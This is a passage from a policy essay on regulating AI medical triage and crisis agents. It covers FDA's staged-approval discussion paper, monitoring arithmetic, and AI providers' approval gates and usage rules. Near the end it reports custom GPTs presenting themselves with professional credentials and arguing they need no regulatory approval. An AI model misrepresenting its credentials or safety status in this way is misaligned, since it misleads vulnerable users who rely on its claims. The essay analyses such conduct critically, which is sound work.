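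Monitoring for near misses is the most convincing reply. Many people with chest pain aren't having a heart attack, so an agent that wrongly tells people with chest pain to rest will give many bad answers for each person it injures. Coleman and Pencina want to collect malfunctions that hurt nobody because they give early warning. Suppose that one bad answer in 50 leads to an injury, and that clinicians read a random 5 per cent of medical conversations and recognise every bad answer. On average, they would find the first after the agent had given 20 bad answers, with an expected 0.4 injuries by then, compared with 20 injuries for a company that waits for reports.

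That calculation assumes that clinicians read the logs promptly and can recognize a bad answer, which is difficult if the user never mentioned the key symptom. It also assumes that someone thinks to look, and nobody at the clinic would search a parking chatbot's logs for signs of a stroke. An AI provider that hosts the model, however, could search the traffic of all its deployers.

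## The case for approving in stages and monitoring throughout

A regulator can approve an AI agent in stages. It can permit a limited use on modest evidence, monitor that use closely, and widen the permission if the results are good. Doctors enter practice in much the same way. They pass exams, treat patients under supervision and only later work alone. FDA considers this comparison in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper it published on 18 August 2026. In the paper, the agency also explores how to rate a product's risk, test the product before sale and monitor it in use, and asks the public 26 questions.

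### Placing an agent on FDA's grid

FDA's method for rating risk has two axes. One covers what the software does and how independently it does it, and the other covers how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives four positions on the activity axis:

1. Non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future heart attack.
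2. Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Action under a health professional's supervision.
4. Fully autonomous action, such as prescribing a drug with no professional involved.

The consequence axis runs from limited to severe. Innolitics reports that FDA puts advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy low on the grid and puts advice on whether chest pain needs the emergency department high on it, although both only give information. Among autonomous actions, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

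A maker can't lower its software's rating by choosing softer words. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), another law firm's account, explains that advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. FDA is also considering a higher rating for software that patients use themselves, because they are less able to spot a wrong answer.

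Two invented agents show how the grid would work. A hospital's triage agent asks callers about their symptoms and tells them where to go. A charity's crisis agent chats with students who feel low. FDA's examples suggest roughly these positions:

| What the agent does | Activity | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Triage agent tells a caller with chest pain where to go | Action-directing information | Severe |
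| Triage agent books a routine appointment without asking a nurse | Fully autonomous action | Severe if the caller needed an ambulance |
| Crisis agent describes ways to sleep better before exams | Non-directive information | Limited, unless the student is hiding suicidal thoughts |
| Crisis agent urges a student to ring a crisis line now | Action-directing information | Severe |
| Crisis agent alerts emergency services by itself | Fully autonomous action | Severe if it fails to alert them, and possibly also if it alerts them needlessly |

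The triage agent is high on the consequence axis from its first answer. The crisis agent can move across most of the grid in a single evening, from sleep advice to an emergency call. FDA is considering whether to assess such products over whole, realistic conversations. A reviewer who did so would presumably rate the crisis agent by where its conversations can end up. The agency also wants to count needless escalation as a harm. For example, a student visited by police over a gloomy joke may not confide in anyone next time.

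The grid suits crisis work less well than it suits triage, because its second axis measures the harm from relying on an incorrect output. A reply can hurt a suicidal person without containing anything incorrect, for example by agreeing too warmly that things are hopeless.

It is also unclear what would follow from a product's position on the grid. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the grid as a heuristic that does not determine whether a product is a device or what its risk class is. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA has not said how much testing or monitoring each region would require. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants objective criteria for deciding where a product belongs on the grid. Until FDA supplies those criteria, the makers of two similar triage agents could reasonably place their products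 in different regions.

### An exam, then supervised practice

Because nobody can test every input, the FDA proposes testing competencies, as medical exams do. The testing would have two phases, and riskier products would need more evidence.

The first phase is benchmarking, which means running the product through large sets of test cases away from patients. FDA would test the finished product rather than the underlying model, because the instructions, reference documents, filters and screen design that a maker adds can all change the answers. A hospital's triage agent and a clinic's parking chatbot might run on the same model, and a reviewer would learn little about either from a good score for that model.

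Innolitics lists ten elements that FDA might test, chosen to suit each product. Several bear directly on triage and crisis roles:

- how soon the product recognises an emergency that emerges gradually, and whether it reassures people too readily;
- whether it stays within its role when a user pleads with it or tries to trick it;
- whether it asks follow-up questions before settling on an explanation;
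- whether its answers hold up when users rephrase a question or talk for a long time;
- whether it communicates with empathy and avoids coercive language.

For products that act on their own, FDA would also look for a human check before any irreversible step. A product can fail by refusing too often as well as by answering too freely, so a maker could not pass with a product that sends every caller to hospital.

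The list is much better than a set of textbook questions, but its value depends on who writes and marks the tests. Published tests can enter a model's training data, so the model scores well on answers it has effectively seen. FDA asks whether independent organisations could keep secret test sets. It also expects the people judging the answers to be independent of the product's maker and the model's developer, and would apply the same rule to an AI model used as a judge.

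The second phase, clinical confirmation, brings the product closer to real care. FDA describes five forms, which Innolitics ranks by rigour and by how far they expose patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the product on records of real patients' past inputs.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The product handles live cases, but nobody uses its outputs.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors play patients and converse with the product.
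4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the product's performance on real cases.
5. **Prospective study.** The maker follows patients forward from the start of the study, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Actors would be especially useful for testing a crisis agent. An actor can respond to the agent's replies, which a user in shadow deployment never sees. An actor can also wait ten minutes before mentioning pills in a drawer, and is in no danger if the agent responds badly. But testing with actors would be expensive, because ruling out even fairly rare failures takes many conversations. If an agent gives no dangerous answers in *n* representative conversations, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. So 300 conversations without a dangerous answer would still be consistent with a rate of one in 100, and ruling out a rate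 of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes but has not set any.

The pass mark is also undecided. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), FDA might compare a product with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. Wilson Sonsini notes that FDA also lists a comparison with the care a patient would get without the product, which may be no care at all.

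The choice of what to compare an agent with could decide whether it is approved. Suppose a telephone nurse under-triages 5 per cent of urgent cases, an agent under-triages 8 per cent, and 20 per cent of people with nobody to ask wrongly stay at home. The agent is worse than the nurse but much better than no advice. A regulator could sensibly allow it overnight in a town with no night service, but forbid a hospital to replace its nurses with it. These conditions would have to bind the hospital as well as the agent's maker, because the hospital decides whether to keep its nurses.

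*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), by a device regulation specialist who writes for the FDA Law Blog, identifies a gap earlier in the process. Lenz notes that makers normally derive their pass marks from a specification of what the product must do, but FDA has not discussed how to write one for a product whose outputs vary. Without a specification, a maker could pass demanding tests that had little to do with the product's job.

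### Trading certainty before sale for monitoring after it

The central question of the discussion paper is the exchange that Innolitics has pressed for, less certainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. FDA describes three kinds of monitoring:

- The maker repeats the benchmark tests on a schedule, and also after an event such as a change to the underlying model.
- Independent clinicians read samples of real conversations and judge them against fixed criteria.
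- The maker watches for drift, meaning a change in the users, the incoming data or the model that could make performance worse.

Results from before the launch would serve as the baseline. MedTech Dive reports that manufacturers would be responsible for the monitoring, though hospitals, clinicians and payers might have a part. The FDA also asks whether a second AI system could do some of the supervising, and how to evaluate that system.

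An invented example shows what approval in stages could gain. Suppose FDA first requires an agent to complete 300 flawless conversations with actors. It then allows 3,000 real conversations, at 1,000 a week, if clinicians read every one within a day and the maker suspends the agent at the third dangerous answer. The agent goes into wide use only if it passes both stages.

| True rate of dangerous answers | Chance of passing the 300 tests | Chance of then finishing the 3,000 conversations |
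|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | Close to 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 42% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | More than 99% |

The limited launch stops nearly all the worst agents that passed the tests and hardly ever stops a good one, but it does expose real people to dangerous answers. An agent that gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100 conversations would reach its third after about 300 conversations, and might give one or two more before the clinicians caught up on their reading. If one dangerous answer in 50 causes an injury, those four or five answers would cause about 0.1 injuries on average. At five minutes each, reading 3,000 conversations would take 250 hours, which is much less work than most clinical trials require.

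The middle row is the reason to keep monitoring. An agent that passed both stages but answered dangerously in one in 1,000 conversations would give about 100 dangerous answers a week once it was handling 100,000 conversations a week. Repeating the benchmark might miss them, but clinicians who read a random 5 per cent of conversations would catch about five a week, provided they recognised them. For a crisis agent, the estimate of one injury in 50 may be much too low, and a regulator would have reason to demand more evidence before the first real conversation.

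The discussion paper does not commit FDA to any of this. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper also leaves open whether current law would allow the approaches it describes. Lenz thinks that the testing before sale would fit existing processes, while the monitoring might need new legal powers. This is a problem for the staged approach, because FDA can clearly ask for less evidence before launch but may be unable to require the monitoring that was meant to replace it. Formal policy may also be some way off. Covington notes that FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance years after that.

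### What the model's developer would disclose

A model's developer could voluntarily deposit a confidential file, called a "Foundation Model Device Master File", with FDA. If the developer agreed, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents.

Drug regulation has long had something similar. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) describes drug master files, which often hold manufacturing details that a supplier doesn't want its customers to see. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive gives the example of a gel capsule whose manufacturer may keep the recipe secret from the drug company, even though FDA needs it to judge the drug.

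The comparison becomes less apt over time, because a capsule stays much the same while models change. For a triage agent, perhaps the most useful item on FDA's list of contents is therefore a commitment to give notice of updates. The list also includes the origins of the training data, known failures in health care, results for different groups of patients, and whether the model keeps logs that someone can audit. FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose this information. Health care may be a small part of a large AI provider's business, and plaintiffs could use a file that lists the model's medical failures as evidence against the provider. Device makers could change the incentive by choosing models that have a file, but only if several comparable models were available.

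### FDA has tried parts of this before

Accepting less evidence before approval in exchange for more oversight afterwards is a fairly old idea. Citeline's *Are You On The List?* reported that FDA, following a pledge in 2014, had identified 21 types of high-risk device, including silicone breast implants, for which it might move some data requirements to after approval. In a 2019 notice, FDA described guidance on when it could accept more uncertainty before sale, "balanced by postmarket controls". The guidance covered premarket approval, De Novo requests and an exemption for devices that treat rare conditions.

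FDA's "breakthrough" category covers devices that offer better treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. According to the National Law Review, FDA gave three reasons for accepting more uncertainty about these devices: earlier access probably benefits public health, patients may be more willing to accept the uncertainty, and it may be appropriate to collect some of the data later. The second reason does not apply well to triage chatbots. A patient with a failing heart can discuss an unproven implant with a surgeon, but someone who types "my arm feels heavy" into a chatbot has not agreed to accept uncertainty about its advice.

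In its comments on the draft of that guidance, the consumer group CSPI called it reasonable for FDA to consider public need, likely benefit and the feasibility of collecting data afterwards when deciding how much uncertainty to accept. Feasibility is a serious problem for triage, because an agent's maker sees the conversation but doesn't learn whether the caller had a heart attack the next day. A hospital that runs its own agent can link some conversations to its records, but the maker of an app with users in 40 countries mostly has no such records to use.

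Lenz writes that, in her experience, FDA's device centre has "been reluctant to adopt this trade-off", whatever the guidance allows. She offers no figures, and other practitioners may have seen more flexibility. But her account fits reviewers' incentives, since they are more likely to be blamed for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one.

FDA has recently gone further with a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Guidance From the Digital Health Advisory Committee on AI Considerations* reports that, as of November 2025, FDA had authorised no AI-enabled device for a mental health condition, but in the pilot a voice agent for therapy can now reach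 patients without that authorisation. Because some people who seek therapy are suicidal, TEMPO is a closer test of staged control in a crisis role than any of the older schemes.

A maker can also begin with a narrow function. FDA cleared UpDoc, a product for following up with patients between visits, in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational model built around a fixed protocol and supervised by clinicians. This seems to conflict with MedTech Dive's report that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, unless the two sources define the term differently. The design is a sensible first stage for triage because the model would handle the conversation, while rules that clinicians wrote in advance would determine who needs an ambulance.

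### Approving changes, and approving companies

Any staged scheme needs a way to handle new versions. FDA's main tool for this is the predetermined change control plan, which must list the planned changes, set limits on them and explain how the maker will check each one. Covington notes that FDA authorised the first plans in 2020, several years before Congress gave it explicit power to do so.

FDA had less success with a more radical idea, the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche. FDA would assess the developer, then give a trusted developer's products a lighter review. That would suit software that changes every few weeks, since the regulator would not need to look at every version. In its 2022 report on the pilot, FDA concluded that it could not make the approach work under existing law and that such a system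 would need new legislation. Device law requires a judgement about each device, even when the company has a good record.

The two cases suggest how far FDA can go without Congress. Change plans add to the authorisation of a particular device, and FDA could start using them without waiting for legislation, whereas Pre-Cert would have replaced part of that authorisation. A limited launch with conditions looks more like a change plan, provided that the maker still shows a reasonable assurance of safety for the limited use. Even with legal authority, Pre-Cert would have been a poor fit for triage, because a company can write excellent software and fix faults quickly without knowing anything about strokes.

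The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has examined what a change plan for AI would have to contain. Its AI Airlock programme works through regulatory problems with the makers of real products. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports that the programme's second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, took seven technologies from 51 applicants. At a simulation workshop on 11 February 2026, regulators, clinicians, companies and researchers discussed how draft rules would apply to three products. One is an AI model that summarises patient notes, another is DeepX AI's Dermosight, which helps clinicians triage suspicious skin lesions photographed in pharmacies, and the third helps to identify inherited eye disease.

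MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* records several conclusions that bear on triage agents:

- A plan can't cover a change to the intended purpose or the risk class.
- Most participants considered a move from professional users to lay users significant.
- A maker should not put a change into a plan if it can't adequately monitor the effect.
- Monitoring should be able to detect when people use a product for something other than its intended purpose.
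- Many small changes can add up to a new product, and somebody has to keep count.

The rule about monitoring would exclude a lot. If an AI provider alters a model without telling anyone, the maker of a triage agent doesn't know to look for an effect. Small changes can also add up. An agent that under-triages 4 per cent of urgent cases could reach 9 per cent after ten updates that each added half a percentage point, and no single update would break a limit of one point. Testing each new version against the original baseline, as FDA suggests, would catch this, as long as the maker doesn't reset the baseline after every update.

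The workshop produced opinions rather than measurements, and MHRA says these opinions are not its policy. Participants disagreed about how closely a regulator should be involved and could not say when accumulated changes should trigger a new review. UK device law does not yet formally provide for change plans, and MHRA's guidance on them was still untried.

### Would a licence work for software?

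Some researchers would take the comparison with doctors further. In a passage quoted by RAPS, FDA describes two recent studies that found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" to review effectively under the present device rules. The studies proposed a system modelled on medical training, with licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. Innolitics reports that FDA cites a licensure framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (*JAMA*, 2026) and an article by Freyer and colleagues with proposals for AI agents (*Nature Medicine*, 2025).

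A licence has advantages for this kind of product. It defines a scope of practice, so an agent licensed to discuss skin rashes would have no permission to handle chest pain, and its holder has to renew it. Unlike a doctor, an agent can also retake its exam overnight after every update. Publishing the results would let a small clinic compare agents it lacks the means to test.

But an exam is weaker evidence about a model than about a person. Examiners can rely on a doctor who can explain the signs of a stroke to nearly always recognise one in a patient who describes it badly, but a model may explain the signs and still miss the stroke. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another. If one in 1,000 doctors has a dangerous blind spot about blood clots, a few of their patients suffer, while a popular agent with the same blind spot would repeat the mistake in every conversation where it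 mattered. So the pass mark for an agent probably has to be higher than for a doctor, even if its average performance is the same.

Supervised practice carries over from medical training to AI agents better than the exam does. A senior doctor watches a junior one with real patients because exams miss things, and the 3,000 conversations in the example above would serve the same purpose. Deciding when to end supervision is difficult. A hospital that has seen a junior doctor improve for two years can expect the improvement to last, but an agent's good record applies to a particular version, which the AI provider may retire a month later.

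### Conditions need a penalty

Approval in stages depends on what happens to a company that breaks the conditions of its approval. Once the company is selling everywhere, it gains little from paying for further evidence. Suppose proper monitoring costs $500,000 a year and a suspension for neglecting it would cost the company $4 million. If the company puts the chance of suspension that year at 5 per cent, the expected cost of neglect is $200,000, so it saves money by not monitoring properly. Monitoring would save it money only if the chance of suspension exceeded 12.5 per cent.

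Regulators may find it hard to make the threat of suspension believable once a hospital has closed its nurse line. Suspension would then harm patients immediately, while poor monitoring only might harm them, so an official could easily decide to send another letter instead.

If permission expired on a fixed date, the company would automatically lose the right to sell unless it had submitted the results and the regulator had accepted them, so nobody at the agency would have to decide to pull a popular product. The limit of 3,000 conversations works the same way. Deployers would need a matching condition, such as a hospital keeping its nurse line open until the agent has permission for wide use, because otherwise each stage would make it harder for the regulator to refuse the next one.

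Some conditions also depend on a company other than the one that accepts them. A maker can promise to test every new version of the underlying model before patients use it, but it needs the AI provider to announce changes and keep the old version running until testing is done. A master file would not oblige the provider to do either unless the provider had agreed to. The maker would have to get both commitments by contract, which a small firm may not manage with one of the largest AI companies.

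## What AI companies have done with their own gates

AI providers can approve uses in advance without a new law, because they control who can use their models. For about two years, OpenAI reviewed every application built on its models, then stopped. Its reasons for stopping, and the rules it and its competitors apply now, are the main evidence on how provider approval might work for triage and crisis roles.

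### OpenAI's review and its end

In June 2020 OpenAI opened its models to other companies through an API, a connection that lets a developer's software send text to a model and get text back. In answers to common questions, updated that September, OpenAI (2020) said that an application had to pass a production review before it could go live. Reviewers asked:

- Does OpenAI currently support this use?
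- How open-ended is the application?
- How risky is it?
- How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
- Who are the end users?

OpenAI called open-endedness a key factor. It thought applications that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject were especially easy to misuse, and that developers could make them safer by limiting topics, filtering output or keeping a person involved. A reviewer who followed this advice might have required the clinic to limit its chatbot to questions about parking and opening hours.

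OpenAI typically replied to requests for pre-launch review within two business days. According to Packt's *Going live*, an extract from a developers' handbook, an application counted as live once it served more than five people, and a developer who launched without approval could lose access immediately. On the request form, developers described their safeguards and linked to a video of no more than two minutes per feature, which had to include at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. In the forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, OpenAI told a developer that a high-level summary of the system should be enough.

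An article in the AI Incident Database quotes OpenAI's warning that healthcare was in a "high stakes" category because people rely on medical information for life-or-death decisions. But a two-minute video of an application could not have shown whether it would recognise a stroke that the user described badly.

OpenAI relaxed its controls in stages. In November 2021 it ended the waiting list for access but kept its pre-launch review (OpenAI, 2021). The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) dates the next two steps. From 25 October 2022 developers could launch without waiting for approval, once they had submitted a new form confirming their own compliance with OpenAI's policies. On 9 November OpenAI stopped requiring registration. In a notice quoted in the forum thread *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, it said that automated and manual monitoring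 would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers".

The change got wider attention on 1 March 2023, when TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reported it alongside new data rules. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had moved to identifying problem applications by monitoring their traffic. The company was comfortable with this, the spokesperson said, because "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process" and because its monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year.

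OpenAI had evidence that use reveals problems that review misses. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3, many of kinds it had not foreseen or had not expected to be so common, such as spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI had also capped the length of outputs because it expected propagandists to want long texts, but it found in a pilot study that the caps had little effect on policy violations. These were deliberate abuses, however. Monitoring may catch a spammer who sends thousands of similar requests more easily than a well-meaning clinic whose dangerous chatbot gets ordinary questions and gives plausible answers.

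### What a high approval rate can mean

The approval rate is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI may have approved nearly every application because its reviewers couldn't tell good ones from bad ones, or because developers with bad ideas read the rules and never applied.

Suppose 1,000 developers have ideas for applications, and 100 of the ideas are dangerous. A review that deters most of the dangerous ones can have the same approval rate as a review that refuses a few applications at random:

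| | Review that deters | Review that refuses at random |
|---|---|---|
| Safe applications submitted | 900 | 900 |
| Dangerous applications submitted | 10 | 100 |
| Applications refused | 9, of which 8 dangerous | 10, of which 1 dangerous |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Dangerous applications launched | 2 | 99 |

The rate also doesn't reflect any improvements that applicants made at the reviewers' request. OpenAI said on its form that it might ask for more information before deciding, and an application approved after gaining a topic filter at that stage would count the same as any other approval.

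To separate these explanations, someone would need to count the serious problems in new applications from before and after October 2022. Better monitoring would complicate even that comparison, because it would find more problems in the later group even if there were no more of them. TechCrunch reported no such figures. OpenAI nevertheless recommended advance review to others. Its *Best practices for deploying language models* lists application approval among the ways to enforce a provider's rules.

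### The rules at the end of 2026

After the review ended, OpenAI relied on written rules. Its *Usage policies* (2023) banned using its models to tell people that they had or did not have a certain health condition, and required a disclaimer on consumer medical products. An agent could comply with the ban and still tell someone having a stroke to "see your doctor tomorrow", because that advice doesn't name a condition.

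The current rules are closer to triage. OpenAI's latest rules took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* explicitly mentions triage. For comparison, the table also covers Microsoft's access rules from June 2026 and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), which apply to developers building on Gemini models.

| Provider | What needs its approval first | Rule for medical uses |
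|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | National security, intelligence and law enforcement uses; services that give third parties direct access to its models | A licensed professional must be appropriately involved in tailored advice that requires a licence; a human must review high-stakes medical actions |
| Anthropic | Adjusted safeguards for some cybersecurity and life-science work | A qualified person must review triage advice or a mental-health assessment before anyone relies on it, and the person advised must be told that AI was used |
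| Microsoft | Designated models; turning off safety filters or abuse monitoring | Its general product terms and code of conduct apply |
| Google | Possibly applications with looser safety settings | No clinical practice, no medical advice and no use that needs device clearance |

None of the four would review the clinic's chatbot before launch. OpenAI says its approval requirement for intermediaries does not apply to an application merely because it runs on OpenAI's models. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists the approval requirements among the main changes, but none of them concerns medicine.

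Anthropic's condition is strict if taken literally, because a qualified person with the authority to change the advice must review it before it reaches the patient. A deployer whose chatbot answers symptom questions at night can't comply unless a nurse is on duty to read each answer. OpenAI's phrase "appropriate involvement" is looser, and a deployer might argue that a doctor who helped design the agent satisfies it.

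Both policies fit crisis conversations less well. Anthropic requires human review when its model assesses a mental health condition, but exempts general wellness content, such as education about sleep or stress. A student who starts by asking about insomnia and ends by talking about suicide may cross that boundary partway through the conversation, when no reviewer is present. Both companies ban the promotion of suicide and self-harm, but that ban doesn't cover a well-intentioned reply that misses the danger.

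Deployers apply all these conditions themselves. Neither company's general policy requires a deployer to prove before launch that the nurse or psychologist is in place. Both companies say they monitor for violations, but a model's traffic may not show whether a nurse read an answer before the patient did. Because the conditions bind customers and users, they don't require the provider to have a clinician review its own assistant's answers to the public.

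In July 2024, Microsoft required customers using OpenAI's models on its cloud service to register, declare every intended use, and submit another form for each new use (*Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service*). By November 2024, it no longer required registration for ordinary uses (*Limited access for Azure OpenAI Service*). Microsoft still requires registration for some services, including face identification and some synthetic-voice features.

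A customer with highly sensitive data, such as a hospital, can also apply to stop Microsoft from storing its prompts and having staff read them. If Microsoft agrees, the hospital must do the monitoring itself, because neither Microsoft's old check on uses nor its normal check on traffic applies.

Google's ban is the plainest of the four, and it still seems to be in force. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of the version dated 23 March 2026, reports that clinical and device-regulated uses remain prohibited. A company that asks FDA to clear a triage agent built on the Gemini API therefore reveals that it is breaking Google's terms, while one that calls the same agent a wellness guide attracts less attention. Developers may be able to avoid the ban by using Google's cloud platform directly, which the 2024 terms do not govern. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited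 Use Policy* (2024) is less strict for the products it covers. It bans automated healthcare decisions that damage people's rights, but only if no human supervises them.

### Where a provider still checks first

Anthropic's programme for security professionals shows how much a provider can demand when it wants to. Its models block some security work, such as testing whether an attack on a computer system would succeed, because criminals could use the same help. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out how customers can get these blocks relaxed at three levels:

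- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software. Anthropic verifies the applicant's identity, and aims to decide within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems. Applicants need evidence such as a testing accreditation or certified staff. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** covers testing of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government and sets no target.

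Approval normally covers only an organisation's internal work, and each product or service it sells needs a separate application. Anthropic will consider a service in which the applicant's staff review everything before the customer receives it. It will also consider a defensive product whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that customers can prompt freely. Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access if it sees violations.

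Under a medical version of these rules, the clinic would have to verify its clinicians' licences, name someone responsible and apply separately for its triage chatbot. Anthropic would then reject the application because patients can type whatever they like into the chatbot.

This kind of review establishes who the applicants are and what they want to do, but it doesn't measure how well the model does the work. That makes sense in security, where the main fear is a dishonest customer. An honest hospital with excellent doctors can still deploy an agent that misses strokes, so a medical gate would need performance tests as well. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also focuses on the customer, giving selected institutions a less restricted service after considering their biosafety and security controls, among other things.

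Security firms also have a reason to apply, because the model refuses some of their requests until they do. A clinic has no such reason if the model already answers questions about symptoms. To create one, the provider would have to make its model refuse triage for every unapproved deployer. Then the woman whose father is slurring his speech might get a refusal instead of advice to call an ambulance. The provider could allow emergency warnings and block everything else, but deciding that a symptom needs no warning is itself triage.

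### A thousand health chatbots in one store

OpenAI also runs a store for custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and share. Chu, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI’s healthcare professional role creep*, searched the store over five days in September 2024, using 21 terms such as "nurse", "therapist" and "cancer". They recorded each GPT's name, description and number of conversations, and checked whether it appeared in the US, EU and Australian lists of authorised AI devices.

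They found 1,055 health-related GPTs, more than half of them about psychology, and none was on the lists. The names or descriptions of 624 included a professional title such as doctor, psychiatrist or nurse. One was presented as an "advanced practice nurse with diagnostic and prescriptive authority". Most were little used, and ten products accounted for over 80 per cent of the roughly 360,000 conversations. The most popular, "Therapist • Psychologist", had more than 200,000 of them, though its description excluded medical therapy. It invited people to get in touch whenever they needed emotional support, and someone in a crisis might well do so.

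The researchers also questioned the ten most-used GPTs about themselves. Two declined to answer, and none of the other eight could cite specific evidence of its safety. Seven argued that they needed no regulatory approval. Their answers are poor evidence of their legal status, because a model can invent claims about itself, but a worried user who asked would have read the same claims.

The study does not give a rate of violations of the store's rules, because Chu and colleagues did not check the quality of medical answers, they accept that many of the products may fall outside device law, and OpenAI has changed its rules several times. The self-described nurse would clearly break OpenAI's November 2026 policy, which forbids a deployer to imply that an AI holds professional credentials, but a 2024 product can't be judged by a 2026 rule. The study does show that OpenAI could have found hundreds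 of products to review without reading any conversations, because their makers had advertised the role in the title.

### Bug fixes in the queue

OpenAI has since brought back advance review for one kind of product, apps that let people use another company's service within ChatGPT. It reviews these apps before publication. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported in March that more than 300 were available but that the programme had started slowly.

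Developers complained about review delays in a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*. One developer's approved app had been live for over two months, but they could not get a simple bug fix published. Another had waited almost two months for a small interface fix. A third said a first review took about two and a half months and ended in a mistaken rejection, which the developer successfully appealed. Some rejections came without an explanation. These accounts come from a few frustrated developers, so they don't establish the typical wait.

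The delays don't seem to have come from careful scrutiny. One developer saw in usage records that OpenAI had tried an app weeks before sending its decision. An OpenAI employee wrote in the thread that the company had slowed publication while it rebuilt its systems to handle the volume of submissions, and apologised for not telling developers. The employee said publication should now be much faster and asked anyone who waited more than a week to report it. But a developer who had found a bug in a newly approved app then wrote of facing another three-month wait.

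Such a delay could be dangerous for a triage agent. An agent that gives ten dangerous answers a week would give 80 more while a correction waited eight weeks. One remedy is to let developers switch off or narrow a function at once, and to hold back only changes that widen it. This works for removing a feature but is less reliable for new instructions to a language model, because telling an agent to watch for strokes may change how it handles chest pain. A provider could run a short set of safety tests on an urgent fix within hours and finish the full review after release.

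An app does its work on its maker's own server. Another developer in the thread asked the more basic question of how OpenAI could freeze the approved version when it had only the server's address. Nobody in the thread answered. If the maker can change the software on that server after approval, a slow review delays honest developers who submit every update but does little to stop others from skipping review.

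### What a provider can know, and what review costs

Before launch, a provider has the deployer's description of the use and can test its model with the deployer's instructions and reference documents if it asks for them. It can't know what patients will ask, or whether a nurse at the hospital will still be reading the answers months later. The clinic, for example, would have accurately described its chatbot before launch as a tool for parking questions.

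After launch, monitoring traffic can reveal undeclared use for triage. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse content and behaviour for possible violations, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review. Such monitoring may still fail to recognise a bad answer in a crisis. It also needs records, and the data rules that TechCrunch reported in 2023 limited the retention of API customers' data to 30 days, with stricter options for some, so the records might be gone if a family complained in the third month.

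Revenue probably affects how AI companies run their gates, but less through individual refusals than one might expect. OpenAI's old review form listed a price of about $60 per million tokens, the word fragments a model processes, for the company's most capable model. If the clinic's chatbot had 1,000 conversations a month of 1,000 tokens each, the clinic would have paid OpenAI about $60 a month, so refusing it would have cost OpenAI almost nothing. A proper clinical review would have cost far more. Forty hours of a clinician's time at $100 an hour comes to $4,000, or more than five years of the clinic's payments.

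A gate for every small deployer is therefore a poor investment, even for a provider willing to refuse the bad ones, and it delays all the customers who would have passed. OpenAI had described its API as a source of revenue from the start, and TechCrunch linked the end of the review to growing pressure to make a profit after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment. OpenAI's explanation did not mention revenue, though making it easier for developers to launch usually increases sales.

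This explanation partly fits the gates that remain. National security customers are few and their contracts can be large, so reviewing each customer costs little by comparison. The explanation fits Anthropic's two-day check on individual security researchers less well, because their subscriptions bring in little money. But checking a passport is cheap, and a model that helped criminals break into a bank would damage Anthropic far more than losing a subscription.

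The conflict of interest is more direct with a large customer. A hospital chain that pays a provider millions of dollars a year could move to a competitor if a review went badly, and the provider's reviewers would know that. Charging deployers for review would cover its cost but wouldn't remove this conflict, and it would give a small clinic a reason to choose a provider that didn't charge for it.

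## Does stricter review make devices safer, and at what cost?

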